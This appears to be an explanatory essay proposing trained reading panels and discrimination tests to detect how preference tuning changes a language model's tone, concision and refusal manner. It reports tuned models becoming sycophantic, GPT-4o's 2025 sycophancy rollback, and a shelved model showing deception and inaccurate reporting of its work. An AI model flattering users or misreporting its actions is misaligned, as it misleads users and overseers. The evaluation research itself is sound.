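# Small trained panels for detecting how preference tuning changes a language model's behaviour

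## Preference tuning and sensory science: the background

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Developers collect judgments about which answers people or other models prefer, then train the model to produce more answers like those. The training often changes qualities that nobody set out to change, such as the model's tone, the length of its answers or the way it declines a request. A developer checking for such changes is in much the same position as a food company checking whether a product still tastes the same after a recipe change. Food companies use sensory science, in which small groups of people, called panels, serve as measuring instruments. A panel of trained readers could in principle detect changes in a language model. Its members, called assessors, would read answers from the baseline model, as it was before tuning, alongside answers from the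 tuned model.

### How preference tuning works

The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. RLHF usually starts with a model that has already been trained. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company takes a model pre-trained on text, fine-tunes it on a broad set of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning.

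Preference tuning begins with an annotator reading two answers to a prompt and picking the better one. Developers ask for choices because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. Some interfaces also record how much better the chosen answer is, on a five-point scale that allows ties or an eight-point scale that doesn't. In practice, almost everyone discards the gradations and keeps one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer per pair.

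Next, the developers turn the choices into a training signal. They train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a single number, its reward $r$, so that the differences between the numbers reproduce the annotators' choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

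Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as A's lead grows.

Finally, the developers adjust the language model itself. It writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty with strength β keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

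### Why qualities move that nobody asked to move

An annotator chooses between whole answers and does not record whether the preferred one won for its accuracy, its friendly opening or its tidy bullet points. The reward model therefore combines everything that influenced the choice into one number. Lambert lists these influences as helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and the interface on the screen. Methods exist for collecting feedback on individual words or passages, but developers rarely use them extensively.

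Any quality that is even slightly more common in winning answers therefore earns reward, and optimization can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the model that training would reach at its optimum. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers are equally good and equally likely before tuning, but one opens with a friendly remark. Annotators pick the friendly one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. With β at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the friendly version by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, raising its probability from 50% to 88%. Real training runs stop short of the optimum and real reward models are noisier, but the direction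 of the effect is the same.

Small biases of this sort appear in preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length bias in human preferences, and slightly more joy and love in the tone of chosen answers than of rejected ones. Individually, length, sentiment and politeness had only limited influence on which answer people chose. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring personality traits in preference data, scored how strongly annotators favour each trait, with positive scores indicating favour. A friendlier tone scored 0.30, 0.36 and 0.41 in three collections of human judgments. An avoidant tone scored 0.08 in one collection and 0.30 in another, so a developer who switches datasets may unintentionally change the model's manner.

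According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, annotators base their judgment on whichever dimension happens to stand out, and under time pressure they may rely on superficial features.

The reward model then adds distortions of its own. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, most of them near the state of the art. One experiment used school mathematics questions with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a correct one padded to nearly 480 words. A reward model without length bias should rank both correct answers above the incorrect one equally often, but none of the five did. The oldest showed the familiar bias towards long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias,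 favoured short answers instead and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also gave higher scores to wrong answers stated flatly than to wrong answers with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure", and when the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

General knowledge of preference tuning is therefore not enough to predict the side effects of a particular run. One reward model pushes towards longer answers and another towards shorter ones. Correcting a known bias can also cause new problems. Lamparth and colleagues tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a penalty on length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and the model's accuracy dropped on open-ended trivia questions while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence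 and accuracy stayed at their starting level, so the correction had caused the damage. This result comes from one small model and one reward model, but the team also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported the evidence needed to rule out that the correction had replaced one problem with another. They recommend examining the answers the tuned model writes and tracking several qualities in them, including ones the correction did not target.

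Outside the laboratory the best-known case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic before OpenAI withdrew it.

### Sensory science and its three kinds of test

Stone (2018), in *Example food*, describes sensory evaluation as measuring and interpreting how people react to products through their senses. Companies typically use it when a producer moves to a larger plant or has to replace an ingredient that has become expensive. The result is technically a different product, and managers want to know whether anyone will notice, what exactly has changed, and whether buyers will mind. Each of these questions has its own kind of test.

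Discrimination tests establish whether people can perceive a difference between samples. Each assessor tastes coded samples and makes a forced choice, such as picking the odd one out of three in the triangle test. Assessors aren't asked which sample they prefer or how the samples differ. Stone recommends using 20 to 30 people and having each repeat the test, for the same reason that a chemist repeats an analysis.

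Descriptive tests show how products differ. A panel rates the intensity of each quality on an agreed list, commonly 30 to 40 qualities for a food or drink, in each product. Quantitative Descriptive Analysis is a well-known version. Stone puts the optimum panel size at 12 people and the minimum at 10, and reports that having more than 12 adds statistical significance but no further information. In one of his examples, 12 assessors rated the aroma and appearance of competing chardonnays four times, so each wine's score for each quality was the average of 48 ratings.

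Affective tests show how much people like a product, or which of several they prefer. The most common instrument is a nine-point scale from "like extremely" to "dislike extremely". These tests need more people, 75 to 100 according to Stone and usually more than 100 according to *Role of Sensory Evaluation in Consumer Acceptance of Plant-Based Meat Analogs*.

Applied to language models, a discrimination test would show whether readers can tell the tuned model's answers from the baseline model's. A descriptive test might show that the tuned model apologises more and explains less, and an affective test would show which model readers like better. The comparisons used in preference tuning are affective judgments, and a developer can collect a hundred thousand of them without running a discrimination or descriptive test.

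The purpose of a test determines who should serve as an assessor. Discrimination and descriptive tests use people to measure products, so the assessors must be sensitive enough to detect differences. Stone, drawing on more than 50 years of testing around the world, states that about 30% of any population cannot discriminate differences at better than chance, whatever their age, gender or familiarity with the product, and he would screen these people out. Descriptive panels also need training, because their ratings mean little unless everyone uses "bitter" for the same sensation and a 7 for the same strength of it. *The Challenge of Measuring Sweet Taste in Food Ingredients and Products* puts that training at 10 to 120 hours, depending on how complex the product is.

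The need for trained panelists is less clear for discrimination tests. According to *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat*, these tests do not require them, and either experienced tasters or ordinary consumers can take part as long as the two groups are not mixed. The same review describes trained tasters as generally more sensitive and less noisy. The choice depends largely on the purpose of the test. Ordinary consumers are the right panel for learning whether the public will notice a change, but a trained panel is better for learning whether there is a noticeable change at all, which is normally what the developer of a tuned model needs to know first. It is not known whether the figure of 30% holds for readers of text.

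Affective tests need ordinary consumers because they measure how much the people who will buy a product like it. Someone who has spent 80 hours learning to distinguish 35 qualities in a wine no longer drinks it the way a customer does. Differences in liking are also part of what the test measures, so training cannot be used to remove them, and the groups have to be large.

Using these methods on a language model before and after preference tuning is largely a proposal. No published study appears to have done it with a trained panel and compared the results with those of an automated judge, which is a language model instructed to compare or score answers. Forced-choice experiments on telling human from machine are partial precedents. In *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), experts were right 51% of the time, against a chance rate of 20%, and UC San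 Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* used live conversations. Another partial precedent is *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), in which professional copy-editors marked up texts with a set of defined codes.

### Chance, error and power: ten guesses at a coin

Every forced-choice test has to account for luck, since an assessor who perceives nothing will still be right some of the time. Suppose, for example, that someone claims to sense whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails, and agrees to ten trials.

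The analysis starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the person is guessing and has a one-in-two chance of being right each time. Ten guesses can produce 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. One pattern has all ten right, 10 have exactly nine right, and 45 have exactly eight right. A guesser therefore scores eight or more 5.5% of the time (56 out of 1,024) and nine or more 1.1% of the time (11 out of 1,024).

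The experimenter has to set a pass mark before the trials begin. A false alarm occurs when someone who is only guessing reaches that mark by luck and is credited with an ability they don't have. Most fields accept a false alarm rate of at most 5%, which here requires a pass mark of nine out of ten. The opposite error, a missed difference, is to fail someone who does have the ability. Stone calls the risk of this error the β risk, which is unrelated to the β in the tuning formula. Power is the probability of avoiding this error when an ability of a given size exists. The table shows how the two errors trade off over ten trials.

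| Pass mark | False alarm rate (pure guesser) | Power if the person is truly right 70% of the time | Power if truly right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 17.2% | 65.0% | 98.7% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 38.3% | 93.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 14.9% | 73.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 34.9% |

With the pass mark at nine, a person who is right 70% of the time will fail the test in 85 cases out of 100. Lowering the mark would reduce these misses but cause more false alarms. Running 50 trials with a pass mark of 32 keeps the false alarm rate at 3.2% and raises the power for the same person to 86%.

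The same arithmetic explains why Stone wants to screen assessors. Suppose 50 people guess once each, and 30% of them can't sense any difference. If the others are right 70% of the time, the group is right 64% of the time, and the experiment's power to detect the ability drops from 86% to about 56%, even though most of the group still has it.

A confidence interval is more informative than a pass or fail result. It gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions of the experiment. Someone who gets seven right out of ten fails the test but may not have been guessing. The 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%, so the result is consistent with guessing and with being right nine times out of ten. If the person had scored 35 out of 50, which is also 70%, the interval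 would run from about 55% to 82%, excluding both guessing and near-perfect accuracy.

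## What a behavioural shift is, and why liking does not reveal it

A language model will usually write two different texts when asked the same question twice, so it has a distribution of possible answers to each prompt, some likelier than others. A behavioural shift is a difference between the baseline model's distributions and the tuned model's over a stated set of prompts. Comparing distributions instead of single answers keeps a developer from mistaking a model's ordinary variation for an effect of the tuning.

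### Comparing two distributions

Let $p_A(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the baseline model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_B(y \mid x)$ the same for the tuned model. A standard measure of how far apart they are is the total variation distance:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left| p_A(y \mid x) - p_B(y \mid x) \right|$$

$D$ is 0 when the two models give every answer with the same probability, and 1 when they have no answers in common. It is not much use for comparing exact wordings, because almost any further training changes the probability of some word. $D$ is therefore above zero after almost every tuning run, and much of the difference means nothing to a reader. The developer has to choose attributes, which are qualities a reader could notice, and let $y$ stand for the level of an attribute instead of the whole text.

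Suppose the attribute is whether a refusal contains a moral lecture, and that the baseline model lectures in 20% of its refusals and the tuned model in 70%, so $D$ is 0.5. A reader sees one refusal, equally likely to come from either model, and must guess which model wrote it. If the reader judges only by whether there is a lecture, the best policy is to answer "tuned" when there is one and "baseline" when there isn't. This policy is right 75% of the time, which is one half plus half of $D$.

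In a hypothetical example, a team at a company that runs a general-purpose assistant has just finished a preference tuning run. The team has eight assessors and 60 prompts: 20 factual questions, 20 requests for personal advice, and 20 requests that the baseline model nearly always declines. It wants to know whether the tuning changed the assistant's tone, concision or refusal manner. Refusal manner is the way the assistant declines, and it includes several attributes, such as whether the assistant apologises, gives a reason, lectures the user or offers an alternative.

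The team has to freeze both models before it starts, because the model behind a product name can change. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version meant to repeat itself less, and kept the name that developers use to call it.

### Three hard cases

A model's refusals can turn preachy while its refusal rate stays constant. Say the team's baseline model declines 19 of the 20 requests, typically with a brief apology and an offer of something else. The tuned model declines the same 19 but adds a paragraph on why the user shouldn't have asked. The refusal rate is 95% for both, but this is still a behavioural shift because the answers differ in an attribute that readers can see.

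Averages can also hide a shift. Suppose assessors rate warmth from 0 to 10, and the baseline model's answers score 4, 5 and 6 in equal numbers while the tuned model's score 2, 5 and 8. Both average 5, but users of the tuned model now get a cold answer a third of the time and a gushing one another third. Asking people which answer they prefer won't expose this if they always pick the warmer one, because the tuned model wins four of the nine possible pairings, loses four and ties one. Language models can alter the spread of a quality. Wu and colleagues report experiments by Sourati and colleagues in which rewriting by a model cut the variance in the complexity of texts by 21 to 50%. Those experiments involved rewriting, not preference tuning, and the spread narrowed, but an average would still have hidden the change.

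Finally, the change may appear on only a few prompts. If warmth rises by two points on only three of the 60 prompts, the average rises by 0.1, which is easy to dismiss as noise. A team that read only a random 20 of the prompts would miss all three affected ones 29% of the time.

How much such a change matters depends on which prompts it affects. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained five models to sound warmer and found that the warmer versions affirmed users' false beliefs more often, particularly when the prompt expressed sadness. A set of prompts in which no user expresses sadness would understate that change. A finding of "no shift" therefore applies only to the prompts tested.

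### Ability, quality and liking

A gain in ability also changes the distribution of answers, since right answers replace wrong ones, but it differs from a shift in behaviour. Ability is whether a model can reach a correct result, and developers measure it with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. Behaviour is how the model tends to answer. The warmer models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study kept their scores on standard benchmarks, but their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes have consequences. They could apparently still produce the right answers but did so less often, and a developer who checked only the benchmarks would have missed the change.

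Whether a behavioural shift makes an answer better or worse depends on what the answer is for. Shorter answers suit someone checking a fact on a phone but may fail a student who needs the steps. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about stock phrases, noting that reassurance can fit a personal disclosure but be tiresome elsewhere, so counting the phrases doesn't settle whether they are a fault. Sycophancy is even harder to establish, because someone has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

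Liking depends on the readers as well as on the answers. It is also the thing developers measure most, since preference tuning runs on it, and so it is tempting to use preferences to find out what the tuning did. The argument against doing so has three steps:

1. A preference judgment comes without reasons, and several qualities of an answer can influence it at once.
2. Different changes in a model can therefore produce the same pattern of choices, and changes that offset each other can leave the pattern as it was.
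3. So nobody can work back from the choices alone to the change behind them.

How badly this confuses the picture in practice is an empirical question.

### PRISM-X: what people chose and what had changed

The best evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries two years after they first rated model answers. The baseline was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already preference-tuned. The researchers tuned two versions of it further on the earlier ratings. One was tuned on everyone's ratings pooled, and the other had an added component that adapts to each individual. A fourth system received no extra tuning, only a description of the user in its instructions.

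Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw one answer from each of four models without knowing which was which, and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four for at least two minutes and ranked and rated them. They did this four times, on different subjects.

Participants picked the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the baseline 22.0% and the one with the user description 17.7%. Random picking would give each 25%. From these figures alone, the researchers could tell that people liked the tuned models better, but not what the tuning had changed.

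First answers from the tuned models averaged 355 characters, 71 more than the average for the two models without the extra tuning and 49 more than the baseline alone. The answers grew longer even though the models that supplied the original training examples had instructions to stay under 50 words. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that participants would choose it.

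An automated judge, GPT-5.4, then scored every answer on four traits from 1 to 10. Kirk and colleagues estimated how much each trait changed with tuning and, separately, how much participants' 100-point ratings changed with each trait after adjusting for answer length and the other traits.

| Trait | Change in the tuned models | Rating points per one-point increase |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking (acting as a friend instead of a tool) | +0.63 | 1.11 |
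| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no detectable effect |

Of the three traits that rose, specificity had the largest effect on the ratings but changed the least. The trait that changed most had the smallest effect. Someone who inferred the change from what people reward would therefore have wrongly concluded that tuning mainly made the answers more specific. Opinionatedness fell, but it had no detectable effect on the ratings and a small effect on which model participants ranked first. Changes can also offset each other. On these estimates, a model that became one point more sycophantic and about half a point less specific would get the same ratings as before.

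These numbers are correlations, and a point of sycophancy is not comparable to a point of specificity. The judge's repeated runs agreed closely, but human readers might have given different scores. The table compares the tuned models with both of the others, and the unusually short answers from the contender with the user description may have widened some of the gaps.

Kirk and colleagues' study contains a lot of preference data, but they found out what changed by scoring the traits separately. Once those scores exist, researchers can use preference data to learn which of the changes people reward.

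If users choose the tuned model 60% of the time in a large blind comparison with the order randomised, the answers must differ somehow. An even split doesn't show whether they differ, since half the users may like a change that the other half dislike. Different measures of liking can also disagree. In PRISM-X, participants' ratings and the amounts they said they would pay agreed on the best of the four models 72.3% of the time, but stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which model participants spoke to first, only about 30 to 39% of the time.

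### Preferring a change that does harm

People may also like a model more because of a change that is bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people chatted live with a model for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives, and the model either validated them or did not.

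Participants rated the validating answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and in one of the imagined disputes, they were also about 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. But their judgment got worse. Their conviction that they were in the right rose by 25% in the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes, and their willingness to apologise or make amends fell by 10% to 28%. Participants frequently described the validating models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a developer who asked them what they liked would probably not have learned that the models were sycophantic.

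One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied the tone of the replies, which were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, and validation had its effect in either tone. Sycophancy can therefore affect people without warmth, so a panel that checked only tone could pass a model that had become badly sycophantic.

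Cheng and colleagues recruited only Americans fluent in English and compared validation with disapproval, without a neutral condition. They also set the degree of sycophancy themselves, so their experiments tested how people respond to it, not whether preference tuning causes it. PRISM-X provides more direct evidence on whether tuning causes it, and found an increase of half a point on a ten-point scale.

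### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the same problem with a product that hundreds of millions of people used. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

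Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's unease against the favourable results, and it decided to launch on the basis of the results.

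OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

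Human readers caught only part of what the metrics missed. The testers who had concerns worried about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for some time. In the terms of sensory science, they could tell the products apart but could not describe the difference correctly. This matters when deciding whether to launch, because "the tone is a bit different" is a much weaker reason to stop than "it agrees with users who are wrong".

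OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. That may be right, but OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine. Without that false alarm rate, which a formal discrimination test would have supplied, nobody can say how much weight the testers' judgement of "slightly off" deserved at the time.

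After the episode, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. In September 2026 it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had improved in some respects, including laziness, but fell short in staying within the scope of its task and in how it reported its work to the user (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Milwaukee Sun). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the company saw high levels of deception.

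Astra shows that a model's behaviour can now stop its release, but it is a poor precedent for a reading panel. Checking whether a model reported its own actions truthfully requires a record of those actions, which assessors who see only the final answer don't have. The press accounts also do not attribute the problems to preference tuning.

### Testing by hand

Informal checks like OpenAI's are common among people who use these models for work. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical users. Of the 51, 82% had tested models by hand, most often by trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. They judged the answers mainly on correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with their way of working (41%). 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what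 its benchmark scores suggested. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general, but they suggest that people who work with models every day notice things that benchmarks don't measure.

Itzhak and colleagues define this kind of testing as testing in which people adapt both the prompts and the standards for judging the answers to themselves. That makes sense for someone choosing a model for their own use, but it is a serious weakness for detecting a behavioural shift, because a tester who tries new prompts on the new model can't separate a change in the model from a change in the prompts.

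The effect can be large. In one of their experiments, an automated judge compared programming answers from GPT-5.1 and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, from a beginner's point of view. With both models unchanged, rewriting the prompts to suit a beginner raised the win rate from 3% to 77%, while a neutral rewrite raised it only to 6%.

The invented team therefore chooses its 60 prompts before any assessor reads an answer, and gives both models the same ones. It also writes down its three questions, about tone, concision and how the models refuse requests, and gives all eight assessors the same instructions. In the first round, it doesn't ask them which answers they like.

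## Discrimination tests: can readers tell the two models apart?

The simplest way to find out whether tuning changed a model's answers is to ask readers to tell the two models apart. If they succeed more often than chance would explain, the answers differ in a way readers can notice.

The usual procedures come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which recently extended two of them beyond food and drink in *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Triangle test* (2021) and *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Duo-trio test* (2026).

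### The triangle test with answers as samples

The invented team has eight assessors and 60 prompts. To prepare one triangle test, it picks a prompt and generates three answers, two from one model and one from the other. It gives each answer a random three-digit code and shows all three side by side. The instruction might read: "Two of these answers come from the same model and one comes from a different model. Read them from left to right, then mark the one that comes from the different model." The assessor can reread the answers as often as they like, but has to mark one.

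With A for the baseline model and B for the tuned one, there are six possible orders: ABB, BAB, BBA, BAA, ABA and AAB. The team uses each order equally often, so each appears four times in 24 tests. An assessor who always marks the middle answer is then right a third of the time, the same as someone guessing at random.

The instruction to assessors differs slightly from the one for food. Under the ISO procedure, the assessor is told that two of the samples are the same, and the test is restricted to homogeneous products. Two answers from one model can differ in wording, order and even content, unlike two spoonfuls from one pot of soup, which are nearly identical. The assessor therefore has to judge which two answers came from the same model despite those differences.

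This makes the task harder but doesn't improve the odds of guessing correctly. If the tuning changed nothing, all three answers come from the same distribution, and only the team's records mark one of them as odd. Nobody can then do better than one in three on average, however different the texts look. This reasoning depends on using fresh answers for each test. If all eight assessors read the same three texts, one unusual answer can mislead or help them all at once.

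*Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual model of the task, in which each sample leaves a slightly noisy impression and the assessor picks the one farthest from the other two. An assessor who perceives a real difference can therefore still be wrong, because the two answers from the same model sometimes seem the least alike.

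### Four other formats

The table sets out the triangle test and four alternatives, with the questions reworded for model answers.

| Test | What the assessor reads | Question | Balanced orders | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Three coded answers | Which one comes from a different model? | ABB, BAB, BBA, BAA, ABA, AAB | 1/3 |
| Duo-trio | A reference answer, then two coded answers | Which of the two comes from the same model as the reference? | Reference A with AB or BA; reference B with AB or BA | 1/2 |
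| Tetrad | Four coded answers, two from each model | Which answers belong together in pairs? | AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BBAA, BABA, BAAB | 1/3 |
| Directional paired test (2-AFC) | Two coded answers | Which one lectures the user more? | AB, BA | 1/2 |
| Same-different | Two coded answers | Do these come from the same model or from different models? | AA, BB, AB, BA | 1/2 if half the pairs match |

In the duo-trio test, ISO allows the same product to be the reference every time if the assessors know it well. Otherwise, each product serves as the reference equally often. Assessors who have worked with the baseline model for months could always have a baseline answer as the reference, which leaves only two orders to balance. ISO rates the duo-trio test as statistically less efficient than the triangle test but easier for the assessor. This ease may matter for long answers, since the assessor compares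 each text with one fixed reference instead of comparing all three with each other.

The tetrad test has a guessing rate of one in three because there are three ways to split four samples into two pairs. The standards organisation ASTM describes the method in its *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Tetrad Test* and rates it as more efficient than the triangle or duo-trio test. With text, readers have to read and remember four answers instead of three. It is unknown whether the tetrad test is still more efficient when the answers are several hundred words long.

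The directional paired test is the only one of the five that tells assessors which attribute to compare. They can then pick the sample with more of it, which works better than comparing how far apart the samples seem (Christensen, 2023, *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*). But a team that asks only about lecturing can miss a change in warmth.

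It can also be unclear which answer is correct. A confectioner who has added sugar to one batch knows which one should taste sweeter, but the team doesn't know which model lectures more. It can write down a prediction beforehand and count the answers that agree, or it can accept a large majority for either model as a result. With 24 answers and a false alarm rate of at most 5%, at least 17 must agree with a written prediction. Without a prediction, at least 18 must pick the same model.

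In the same-different test, assessors can favour one response whatever they perceive, which Christensen calls response bias. Someone who answers "different" every time gets every mixed pair right and every matched pair wrong, so the team has to count the two kinds of pair separately. If assessors answer "different" for 9 of 12 mixed pairs, that is almost no evidence that they can tell the models apart if they also answer "different" for 8 of 12 matched pairs, but good evidence if they do so for only 3. The bias could be strong with text, because two answers from the same model already look different.

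### Forced choice, blinding and giveaways

ISO doesn't let assessors in a triangle test answer "no difference". Those who notice no difference must pick a sample at random and note in a comments box that they guessed. This rule keeps the guessing rate known. If assessors could answer "no difference", a bold assessor and a cautious one with equally good perception would give different numbers of correct answers, and the team wouldn't know how many to expect by chance.

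The assessors also have to work blind. Under the ISO procedure, staff prepare the samples out of sight, and assessors don't talk to each other until everyone has finished. Assessors are told what kind of product they are testing and what to do, but not the expected effect or their own scores. The team therefore can't tell them that the tuning was supposed to make the assistant friendlier. Assessors also can't go back to an earlier set, since a later one might influence their answer.

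ISO also rules out asking about preference or the size of the difference straight after an assessor picks the odd sample, because that choice can bias the next answer. Researchers don't always follow this rule. Loustau, Lefer and Ducos (2022), in *Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices*, gave triangle tests to 942 untrained consumers and asked them on the same sheet whether they preferred the odd sample or the other two. This makes the preference answers less trustworthy but doesn't affect the count of correct answers.

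A giveaway is anything in the presentation that lets an assessor identify a sample without perceiving the quality under test. For taste tests, ISO recommends coloured or dim lighting to hide irrelevant differences in colour. With model answers, the obvious giveaways are the model's name, a version number, or a sentence in which the assistant says who made it. Fonts, the display of bullet points and the delay before an answer appears can also give a model away. The team should show saved answers in a single layout and use one written rule to remove identifying phrases from both models' answers.

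If the tuned model's answers are twice as long, assessors could tell the two models apart by length alone. ISO requires the same quantity of every sample, but cutting answers to equal length would remove a difference the team wants to measure, since concision is one of its three questions. A team interested only in tone could select answers of similar length, although those might not be typical of either model.

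Rewriting answers does not remove every trace of a model's identity. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) had another model rewrite answers from several language models, and a classifier could still predict which model each answer came from. Summarising the answers made prediction harder, but a summary would presumably also hide much of the behaviour from human readers. The team should therefore remove labels and leave the text unchanged.

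### How many correct answers are enough?

Suppose each of the eight assessors completes three triangle tests, for a total of 24 answers. If everyone is guessing, the expected number correct is eight. The probability of getting at least $k$ correct is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{24} \binom{24}{j} \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{j} \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{24-j}$$

The term for $j = 13$ is the number of ways to choose which 13 answers are correct (2,496,144) times the probability of each pattern, which gives 1.8%. Adding the terms for 14 to 24 brings the total to 2.8%.

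| Correct answers out of 24 | Probability that pure guessing does at least this well |
|---|---|
| 8 | 57.6% |
| 11 | 14.0% |
| 12 | 6.8% |
| 13 | 2.8% |
| 14 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 0.3% |

At the 5% level, the pass mark is 13 correct answers out of 24, because a pass mark of 12 would give a false alarm rate above 5%. With 13, the rate is 2.8%. The calculation treats the 24 answers as independent, although each assessor gives three of them. ISO accepts this when the aim is to show a difference.

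The raw score includes lucky guesses. The usual correction, which Christensen gives for all the forced-choice formats, is

$$p_d = \frac{p_c - p_g}{1 - p_g}$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of a correct answer, $p_g$ is the guessing rate and $p_d$ is the proportion of discriminators. Thirteen correct out of 24 is 54%, which becomes 31% after the correction. The name suggests that 31% of assessors always perceive the difference and the rest never do. Christensen considers that picture almost always unreasonable and prefers to treat $p_d$ as a probability of discriminating. It also depends on the test format, which is one reason to report d′, a measure of the size of the difference, as well.

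### What a significant result establishes

If the team gets 13 or more correct answers, it can conclude that its assessors perceive some difference between the two models on the prompts it used. The probability of scoring that high if everyone is guessing is 2.8%. This doesn't mean there is a 97.2% probability that the models differ, because that probability also depends on how plausible a difference was before the test.

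The test also doesn't show the size or direction of the difference, or identify the attribute responsible, as ISO states in the scope of its triangle standard. Assessors can give their reasons in comments, which may suggest attributes to examine later but are not measurements.

An overall score can hide large differences between test items. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, used 45 short utterances to compare four noise-removal systems with each other and with the clean recordings. Each of 92 volunteers was due to complete 30 triangle tests online, and 1,775 of the 2,541 answers were correct. That is 70%, or about 55% discriminators after correction for guessing. The average for individual utterances ranged from 34%, which is about chance, to 100%, although some of this range comes from the small number of answers for each utterance.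 A developer who tested only a few of the easy utterances would have greatly overestimated how often listeners could hear a difference. The same could happen when comparing language models with only a few prompts.

People can also hear a difference between two recordings without preferring either one. In a second test, the same volunteers could choose either recording or "no preference", and they expressed a preference in 68% of trials. On average, they liked the output of one system, MambAttention, as much as the clean recordings, even though they could tell the two apart more often than chance. Widely used automatic scores were a poor substitute for listening. Differences in PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality, barely correlated with how often people could tell two recordings apart (0.05), while the best of the 20 measures reached 0.62.

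Two of the three recordings in Jepsen and Jensen's test were identical, which gave listeners an advantage that readers of model answers would lack. The listeners' 70% score therefore does not predict how well a reading panel would do.

### Why a failed test does not show sameness

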